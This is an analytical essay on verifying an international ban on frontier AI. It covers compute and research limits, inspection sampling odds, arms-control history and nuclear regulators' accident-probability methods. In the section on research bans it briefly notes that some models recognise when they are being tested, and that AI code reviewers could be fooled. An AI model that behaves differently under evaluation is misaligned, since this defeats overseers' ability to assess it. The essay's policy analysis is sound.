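The lawyer would base the ban on dangerous abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, and regards limits on computation as a crude substitute. But outsiders can count computation. A legislature can therefore choose a definition that closely matches the danger or one that is easy to check, but nobody has yet written a definition that does both.

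### Research on a few chips

The draft treaty's ban on some research into training methods is much harder to check than its limit on computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives an equivalent total of about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in less than four days at the speed assumed earlier. Both figures are below the draft's exemptions of 16 chips and 10²² FLOP, so researchers could do this work without breaking any rule about hardware.

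Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. He lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. How much they can achieve depends mainly on whether the researchers work at sites inspectors already know about.

At declared organisations, such as today's AI companies, inspectors could have an AI system read all code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. They could also station auditors there full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They would still have to make sure that the automated review covered all the code and that nobody could fool the AI system. Changes to training data are harder to judge, partly because an agreement would have to define which improvements are forbidden.

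Inspectors could also look for forbidden research when someone tries to use it. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the best models eventually need more chips. If all large clusters are under supervision, inspectors can review the training code there for methods that nobody knew about when the ban began. Scher considers this check especially valuable. Barnett's finding about small clusters is consistent with the evidence that some improvements depend on scale, because a researcher can find an idea with eight chips and still need thousands to benefit from it. The check would not detect training in a data centre that inspectors don't know exists.

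Secret projects are the hardest case, and the evidence about them comes mostly from people. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment. Scher's model for whistleblowing is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best means of finding secret projects, but gives no estimate of how often they would succeed.

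Other methods can only prompt further investigation. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but researchers cannot predict well how capable a model should be given its computation and data, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. Inspectors could also use lie detectors, but scientists have not established that these work as screening tools.

Interviews and informants also become less useful as AI takes over the research. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the experts' work. Scher thinks AI will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. He is uncertain how well governments could verify such a ban, and he warns that they could use their verification powers against political opponents or legitimate science.

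### The odds of catching a violator

Inspectors rarely see everything even when a rule concerns buildings and chips, so the verification of a ban also produces a probability. Suppose that five of 100 declared data centres are breaking a rule, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they choose none of the five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

so they have a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one violator. If only one site is cheating, the chance is 20 per cent. And a visit is not yet a discovery. If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the 68 per cent falls to 41. A violator who is missing from the list of declared sites has no chance of being in the sample.

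The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections of nuclear material with the same arithmetic. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the number of items to check as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up. N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing a violation that the agency will accept, and D is the smallest number of items that a state would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of material in question. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. Applied to 100 data centres, the formula gives these numbers of inspections:

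| Sites that must cheat (D) | For a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 37 |
| 2 | 11 | 30 | 69 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

To choose D, the agency needs to know how much material is worth detecting. It calls this amount a significant quantity, the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency uses these figures to plan inspections, though the lawyer's essay presents them as limits in nuclear treaties. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and inspectors have to check more often when that time is shorter. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent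 reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

An AI treaty could set its targets in the same way, with chip-days in place of kilograms. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. If each of the 100 sites could conceal 5,800 chip-days a month, at least five would have to cheat to complete the run in a month, and inspectors would need 37 visits for a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. But unlike 8 kilograms of plutonium, 29,000 chip-days become more dangerous over time, because the same ability comes to need less computation. If the computation needed falls to a third in a year, two cheating sites would be enough, and inspectors would need 69 visits. After another year at that rate, one site would be enough, and they would need 90.

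False alarms limit how suspicious inspectors can be. The IAEA generally sets its statistical tests so that, when nothing has been lost, about one test in 100 signals a loss. At that rate, 20 independent tests of honest sites would have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The IAEA has also learned that inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by sampling declared ones. After inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries, the agency began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Where such an agreement is in force, the IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws this conclusion after evaluating all the information it has and finding no sign to the contrary, without a sampling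 formula to support the part about undeclared material.

Even so, the probability of detecting a violation is easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction, which nobody can test with trials. Governments could stage mock violations at willing sites and count how many the inspectors find.

### Why governments refuse inspections

More inspections would improve the odds, but governments have often preferred an arms race to letting inspectors in. Two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state promises not to arm and another tries to check. A deal without inspections can hold only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, their condition is

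[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The right side represents the temptation to arm. An attempt costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in any one period, and success brings a gain of G compared with being caught. The left side represents the deterrent. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if the attempt comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the other side detects it first, with probability τ.

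To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose a government values the deal at 10 and gives up 1 to attempt a violation, which succeeds one time in ten. If success is worth 50, the other side needs only a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt to deter it. If success is worth 110, detection has to be certain, and above 110 no amount of monitoring is enough. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on what a violator expects to gain. For superintelligence, that gain might be enormous, unless governments believe that building it would kill them too.

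Inspections raise τ, but they can also show a rival where to strike. No deal is possible if one side needs more access than the other can safely give. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and Saddam feared that the visits would help his enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

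Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a ship that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft, since civilian factories could easily switch to making bombers and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how weak its defences were. Large AI training sites somewhat resemble the battleships, while research on a few chips is more like the aircraft factories, though even less visible.

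In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. President Kennedy, in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), recalled that the United States had first insisted on 12 to 20 visits a year and then lowered its demand to between eight and ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspections unnecessary but offered two or three for the sake of agreement. He had understood that the Americans would accept two to four, but Kennedy's negotiator denied having said so. Kennedy offered precautions against spying by inspectors on their way to a site. The two sides also disagreed about whether inspectors could visit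 areas where earthquakes were rare. Kennedy wrote that an unidentified tremor in such an area would be highly suspicious.

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in January 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks lists ten meetings before Moscow ended them. By April, the West was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering three, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The letter suggested spreading a quota over several years. The newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* cites press sources who put the quota at 30 inspections in seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The treaty that the three governments signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

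*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies this history to AI, argues that both three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The arithmetic of sampling supports this. If there were 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three random visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number could have provided certainty. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

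Daley expects the conflict to be worse for AI, because better analysis helps inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same data. He thinks a modest agreement to declare large training runs is more plausible than a cap on them, as long as neither side believes a small lead would become permanent.

Coe and Vaynman suggest easing the conflict with a third party, trusted by both sides, that reports only whether a state has complied, and with better sensors that work from outside. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to eliminate a class of missiles after they replaced "anytime anywhere" inspections with narrower ones. The Americans had devised a sensor to recognise banned missiles at a Soviet factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Devices that confirm what a chip is doing without exposing the model could serve the same purpose. Vaynman argues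 in a later book that political upheaval inside a country can also make an agreement possible, and that states which expect deception then sometimes risk one with intensive verification.

### How much error a ban can tolerate

Supporters of a ban accept that inspectors will miss things, but argue that a limit as far below the dangerous level as the one in MIRI's draft can still work despite some failures. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as training a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips.

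Several methods together also catch more violations than one method alone. If three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and they are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5 per cent. The chance stays at 50 per cent if all three fail for the same reason, such as a site that nobody knows about.

The supplement makes a similar case for banning research. Most scientists don't want to break the law, and those who did would have to work without funding or respectable colleagues. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If algorithms then improved in proportion to the effort, a thousandfold margin that would otherwise disappear in 20 months would last about 17 years even if 10 per cent of the work continued. This estimate is probably too hopeful, since the remaining 10 per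 cent could include a well-funded secret state programme, and AI systems could replace many of the researchers who stopped.

The reply is convincing for large training runs in the near future, when a violator would need many chips and governments would have several ways to notice them. It is much weaker for research, and gets weaker still with every improvement researchers make before a ban begins. The supplement acknowledges this. Its plan depends on stopping AI development soon, and it warns that later plans would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

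## How nuclear regulators set and calculate accident probabilities

A regulator who wants to limit the probability of a meltdown has to calculate it, because nobody can measure it by staging meltdowns, the way governments stage mock violations to measure how often inspectors notice them. Nuclear regulators have made such calculations since the 1970s, and Tegmark and Russell both point to reactors when they argue for a probability cap on AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has numerical goals for accidents and a standard method for estimating whether a plant meets them. Tegmark describes a number that a company must prove it meets before it may build, but the NRC does not use its goals that way.

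### Choosing the numbers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, regulators did not use probabilities at first. They picked a set of severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required enough equipment and distance to protect people nearby. Nobody calculated how much risk remained, and a method for doing so arrived only in 1975, with a government study of American reactors.

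Proposals for a numerical limit had started earlier. In 1973 the government's regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that reviews the regulator's work, proposed the same figure in 1976. But the committee's limit was looser, because it counted only accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, while the staff counted any accident that exposed people to more than a set dose of radiation.

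After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the committee drafted a full set of goals. It proposed that large-scale melting of the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, with a separate limit on how often melted fuel leads to a large release of radioactive material. The committee separated the two because it doubted that anyone could show, with high confidence, that melting was much rarer than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the calculation too uncertain. The limit on melting therefore reflected what a company could demonstrate as well as what the public might want.

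The Commission proposed its own goals in 1982, tried out revised goals from 1983, and adopted the final version in August 1986. Its first qualitative goal is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Its second is that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

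Nobody can calculate whether a plant meets goals worded like these, so the Commission added two quantitative objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death, meaning death from radiation soon after an accident, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

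About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The annual limits follow directly:

5×10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5×10⁻⁷ for prompt death, and

2×10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2×10⁻⁶ for cancer.

The Commission chose 0.1 per cent by judgement, although many in the industry had wanted 1 per cent. It considered 0.1 per cent low enough that people near a plant would have no special cause for concern, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

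The Commission left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. The two objectives concern the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people an accident would kill. The committee's 1980 draft gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths, but the Commission did not adopt this. An extinction risk of 5×10⁻⁷ a year would satisfy an objective written like the one for prompt death, but would be 50 to 500 times the risk Russell considers acceptable.

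### Limits on core damage and large releases

To calculate the risk that a reactor accident will kill someone living nearby, analysts must model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation on health. Regulators therefore usually use surrogate measures that are easier to estimate. One is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage a reactor's fuel core. Another is large early release frequency, the equivalent estimate for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

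| Measure | NRC objective or benchmark | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, within 1 mile | 5×10⁻⁷ per year | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| Fatal cancer, within 10 miles | 2×10⁻⁶ per year | 0.1% of the risk from other causes |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Surrogate measure |
| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | Surrogate measure |

The NRC staff's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics* describes such surrogates as a conservative way to compare conventional water-cooled reactors with the health objectives. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer objective if each core damage accident gives the average neighbour less than a 2 per cent chance of fatal cancer. A plant with a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵ meets the prompt death objective if each such release gives the average neighbour less than a 5 per cent chance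 of prompt death.

The core damage benchmark is the figure that Tegmark quoted. The 1983 version of the goals applied it to large-scale core melts, but the NRC made this limit subordinate to the health objectives and dropped it from the final statement in 1986. The NRC said it would instead seek reasonable assurance that no severe core damage accident would occur at any US plant. That aim is much stricter, because if 100 reactors each ran for 40 years at exactly one in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be 33 per cent. A cap on each AI system would have the same weakness if many developers operated systems close to the cap. The NRC later brought the figure back as a benchmark for its staff.

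### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

These frequencies come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the ways an accident can happen, estimate the frequency and consequence of each, and add up the results.

A complete PRA has three levels. At Level 1, analysts start with events that disturb the plant, such as a broken pipe or a fire, and estimate how often the safety systems would fail to protect the core, which is called the core damage frequency. At Level 2, they estimate how often the containment building would then fail, and how much radioactive material would escape and when. At Level 3, they account for weather, population and health effects to estimate the risk to individuals, which they can compare directly with the 1986 objectives.

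The surrogate measures let regulators stop before Level 3, the most laborious level. The NRC has been carrying out its own Level 3 study, and in May 2026 it asked for comments on a draft report, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026).

Analysts use two kinds of diagram to work out how an accident could happen. An event tree starts with one disturbance and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

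Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, and each fails with probability 0.03. If both fail, the plant runs on batteries, and there is a 0.1 probability that nobody restores power in time to save the core. The frequency of this accident sequence is

0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 4.5×10⁻⁶ per year,

or about once in 220,000 years. The core damage frequency is the sum of all such sequences.

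Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 assumes that the generators fail independently. But contaminated fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a shared cause that disables both. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.003, and each generator fails separately with probability 0.027. Both fail with probability

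0.003 + 0.027² ≈ 0.00373,

so the frequency of the sequence rises to 0.05 × 0.00373 × 0.1 ≈ 1.9×10⁻⁵ per year.

That is about four times the first answer, and the shared cause accounts for 80 per cent of it. A third generator would make the accident 33 times rarer if failures were independent, but it reduces the frequency by only 19 per cent if the shared cause disables all three. In that case, the operator would do better to protect the generators it already has.

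The assumption about shared causes could also determine whether a plant is acceptable. In 1985 the advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10 per cent of any objective. For the same plant, this sequence accounts for 4.5 per cent of a core damage limit of one in 10,000 if failures are independent, and 19 per cent if a tenth of them have a shared cause.

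To continue the example through the other two levels, suppose the containment fails early in a tenth of these accidents. That gives 1.9×10⁻⁶ large early releases per year. If each release gives the average neighbour a 3 per cent chance of prompt death, the annual risk is 5.6×10⁻⁸, about a ninth of the NRC's objective. Someone checking the final figure would have to examine each of these inputs, and a real assessment has far more.

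### Mean, median and the limit

The inputs are uncertain, so a careful PRA gives a range for the core damage frequency. Much of that range reflects epistemic uncertainty about the plant. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC staff FAQ, gives an example with a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁶ per year and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The analysts therefore think there is a 5 per cent chance that the true frequency is below 10⁻⁶ and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 10⁻⁴.

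Analysts often assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. The median then lies halfway between the two percentiles on a logarithmic scale, at 1.0×10⁻⁵. The mean is higher, because a small chance of a very high frequency pulls up the average:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.7×10⁻⁵.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, about 1.4. Under a limit of 2×10⁻⁵, this plant would comply if the limit applied to the median but not if it applied to the mean. A regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence would reject the plant under any limit below 10⁻⁴. A law that sets a limit without specifying which statistic it applies to therefore leaves compliance undefined.

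The choice matters more when analysts are more uncertain. In the second column of figures below, the median is the same but the range is wider by a factor of ten at each end.

| Statistic | Staff example | Wider uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Median | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 5.0×10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |

With the wider range, the mean is five times the core damage benchmark, although the median is still a tenth of it. A limit on the mean is harder to meet when a company knows less about its plant, so the company can sometimes meet it by studying the plant more closely without changing anything. A limit on the median would let a company ignore the worst possibilities.

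The Commission chose the mean for its 1986 objectives. This is the more cautious choice, but in the wider case the highest 5 per cent of possible values contribute 88 per cent of the mean, and analysts usually know least about those values. In March 1986 the advisory committee complained that it could find no adequate guidance on including uncertainty in decisions. It asked for best estimates, with a full account of the uncertainties, assumptions and omissions, but added that how to use such uncertain information in a specific decision "remains to be determined".

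### What the goals require in law

American law does not require a company to prove that its reactor will melt down less often than once in 10,000 years. The 1986 goals are a policy statement, which, according to an NRC staff paper, "was not a regulation", though it influenced various regulatory actions. During the trial period that began in 1983, the Commission did not use the goals in licensing or allow anyone to litigate them in its hearings. According to NRC staff, the Commission ruled in 1990 that the goals were for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The Commission decides separately whether each plant gives adequate protection at its site, on the basis of all the Commission's regulations.

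Many of those regulations are prescriptive rules on matters such as emergency cooling, electric power and reactor shutdown systems. In the example above, an inspector can check that the plant has two generators and that they start when tested. The Commission presumes that a plant that follows all the regulations adequately protects the public, so a company can get a licence without showing that the plant meets either health objective.

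Tegmark is right that calculated risks play a part, and their influence has grown. Applicants who use a licensing route that the NRC created in 1989 have to submit a PRA. Since the late 1990s, operators have also been able to use a PRA to support requests to change an existing plant. Under its guidance, the NRC generally accepts a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and considers increases of up to 10⁻⁵ if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. After Fukushima, the agency compared risks with the health objectives when it decided whether to require plants to move spent fuel into dry storage sooner. In these decisions, the NRC considers the calculated risk alongside safety margins and the engineering rules.

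### The dispute over Part 53

NRC staff later tried to give the health objectives more legal force. A 2019 law required the agency to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, which led to a new set of regulations called Part 53. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Some new designs use molten fuel, so "core damage" may have no clear meaning for them.

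The staff wanted to replace many prescriptive requirements with broader standards, and they put the two health objectives into a draft of the rule. They argued in the NRC paper that the older requirements had together kept total risk down, so a rule without them needed a fixed limit on total risk. The objectives would still have been only one of several safety criteria.

The commissioners rejected this in March 2024 and had the staff remove the objectives. The final rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies may use it or the older routes.

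Part 53 treats accidents in two ways. For a set of accidents that the plant's design must withstand, it uses a reference dose of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) over two hours at the edge of the site, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This test does not use probabilities.

For other accidents, an applicant must calculate "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's total risk, and meet an objective for them. The American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026) reproduces the rule's text, which requires that the objectives be acceptable to the NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety". The 1986 health objectives are one acceptable choice, but applicants may propose others, and they may use other systematic methods instead of a PRA. This is closer to a probability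 cap than the older routes, but the rule does not specify the number.

In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) describes several objections to that omission. One commenter wanted a figure for acceptable risk. Another argued that similar applicants could face different standards under the rule, and that no company could realistically develop a measure of total risk and get it approved during a single application, since the NRC had taken years to develop the existing measures. A third feared that the vagueness would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The agency answered that applicants could always use the 1986 objectives and that it would issue guidance on alternatives. It also said that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough".

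The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argues that a measure of total risk could complete a licensing framework for all reactor types.

Critics of binding objectives doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Stein (2022) argues in *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* that such small risks cannot be distinguished from normal variation in the background rate. Suppose that 100,000 people live near a plant and about 200 of them die of cancer each year from other causes. The objective allows the plant to cause 0.2 further deaths a year, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 14, so no survey of the neighbours' health could show whether the plant had complied.

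A commenter on the proposed rule made the related point that "performance" implies something measurable, while a risk is only calculated. The NRC replied that a performance objective can use either a measured or a calculated result. A verifier of a calculated risk can still examine only the calculation and the evidence behind it.

Another commenter proposed dropping the health objectives for any reactor whose worst postulated accident would give someone at the site boundary a dose of less than 1 rem. The agency declined to change the rule, noting that the objectives were optional. The proposal would make verification easier, because a regulator who can confirm that the worst accident is harmless does not need to know its probability, but it works only if the worst accident has been identified.

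The details of Part 53 were still changing in late 2026. In August the NRC published a draft guide to acceptable measures and objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), and took comments on it until 21 September. A separate NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend Part 53 again. It responds to an order by President Trump that asked for "data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments concentrate on credible risks. The NRC would set the thresholds for categorizing accidents in guidance rather than in the regulation.

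### Britain's two limits

British regulators use a pair of numbers for each risk. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite one in 10,000 and one in a million per year for the death of a member of the public. When a risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable applies even below the lower number. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation use the accident targets to decide how hard to press an operator. Like the American goals, these targets are not legal limits.

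A plant that only just met both American objectives would expose a close neighbour to a total risk of about 2.5×10⁻⁶ a year. This is one-fortieth of the upper British number but 2.5 times the lower one, so a British inspector would still ask what more the operator could reasonably do. Britain also has two targets for accidents that kill 100 people or more, one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year. The lower target equals the meltdown risk that Russell takes as acceptable, but it applies to a much worse event than a contained meltdown.

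The American advisory committee had also proposed paired limits in its 1980 draft. A small error in an estimate can turn approval into refusal when there is a single limit, but when there are two limits far apart, it usually changes only how much more the operator has to do. However, the range in the NRC staff's example spans a factor of 100, as wide as the gap between the two British limits, so an estimate that uncertain might not show whether a plant is near the top or bottom of the band.

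## How well nuclear risk estimates can be checked

A regulator can check a calculated accident frequency by comparing it with the accidents reactors have had or by examining the calculation. Nuclear regulators have tried both since the 1970s.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a reactor has a probability p of core damage in any one year. The chance of n reactor-years without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

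(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

To confirm the NRC's benchmark of 10⁻⁴, a fleet would therefore need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's reactors add about 450 reactor-years each year, according to Visualizing Energy, a university-based research group.

| Limit per reactor-year | Reactor-years needed without core damage | Time for the world's reactors |
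|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 7 years |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 67 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 670 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 67,000 years |

Most fleets that complied would fail this test. If the true frequency were exactly 10⁻⁴, a fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. It would need a true frequency of 2.3×10⁻⁵ for an even chance of passing, and 3.5×10⁻⁶ for a 90 per cent chance. A single accident raises the requirement to about 47,000 reactor-years.

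Short accident-free records prove very little, although officials have often cited them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) quotes an Indian prime minister who called the country's record over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Even India's later total of 394 reactor-years shows only that the accident frequency is probably below one in 130 per reactor-year. The American study of 1975 made a similar argument from 200 reactor-years without melted fuel. That record supports a bound of one in 67 per reactor-year, while the study's own estimate was one in 20,000.

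Experience can refute an estimate much faster than it can confirm one. Raju recalls that Boeing expected the batteries of its 787 aircraft to vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but they did so twice in the first 52,000.

### Counting the accidents

Raju counted eight accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel in commercial reactors over 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Three were at Fukushima in 2011. The others were at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989).

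Raju compared this record with the figures that manufacturers and operators give for new reactors. The French company Areva, for example, claimed a core damage frequency of 7.1×10⁻⁷ for its EPR design. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the entire history of nuclear power would be about 0.01. Raju first assumed that all frequencies were equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to update on the record. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, he calculated a probability of about 3×10⁻¹⁸ that the true frequency is as low as Areva claimed.

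Areva's figure was for a new design, the EPR, but the reactors that melted were old ones. Raju therefore repeated the calculation on the assumption that safety had improved exponentially, by up to a factor of 50. The probability rose only to 10⁻¹¹, but this result depends largely on the factor of 50. Dividing the observed frequency by 50 gives about 10⁻⁵, which is still 15 times Areva's figure. For Areva's figure to be correct, the EPR would have to be more than 700 times safer than the historical average, which Raju's assumption rules out. He shows that moderate improvement cannot reconcile the two numbers, but he cannot exclude a very large improvement in a new design.

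The record is much less decisive against a benchmark of 10⁻⁴, because the result depends on what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count only four core melts at power reactors through 2011. They count Fukushima as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. They also include a 1967 melt at a British reactor and leave out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald. Visualizing Energy counts ten core damage events through 2021 because it includes experimental reactors.

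| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 |

If the true average were 10⁻⁴, the chance of six or more accidents in Raju's period would be about 0.5 per cent, and the chance of four or more in Rose and Sweeting's would be about 6 per cent. A statistician using the usual 5 per cent threshold would therefore reject the benchmark using Raju's count but not using Rose and Sweeting's. The choice between the counts depends on questions such as whether the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at Saint-Laurent was a core damage accident.

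Most other statistical studies are critical of PRA. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that such studies have almost universally found that PRA dramatically underestimates accident risk. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the error at a factor of about 100 for nuclear events costing more than a billion dollars. Studies of core damage all draw on the same few accidents, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

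Raju also infers that reactor suppliers don't believe their own figures from how they behave. An accident like Fukushima might cost $200 billion. At a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, which Indian officials claimed for two Russian-designed reactors, the expected cost is only $20,000 a year for each reactor, yet suppliers refused to accept even limited liability under Indian law. This is weak evidence at best, since a company that trusts the estimate may still refuse a very small chance of ruin.

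### Whether past accidents are a fair test

Siu and colleagues wrote their FAQ for the NRC partly to answer critics who had made such comparisons after Fukushima. They reply that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as "exchangeable", with the same design and operating conditions. But recent estimates for American plants range from 4×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Operators have also changed their plants many times, after accidents and after risk assessments that exposed weaknesses. The NRC staff therefore consider a worldwide average too coarse for decisions about a particular plant.

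A list of past accidents that includes Chernobyl cannot give the core damage frequency of an individual plant. An inland reactor in Illinois, for example, faces no risk from tsunamis. There is also some evidence that safety has improved. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all known incidents, most of them minor, fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. This drop by a factor of 2.5 is far smaller than the factor of 700 needed for Areva's figure to be correct, though core damage could have declined faster than minor incidents.

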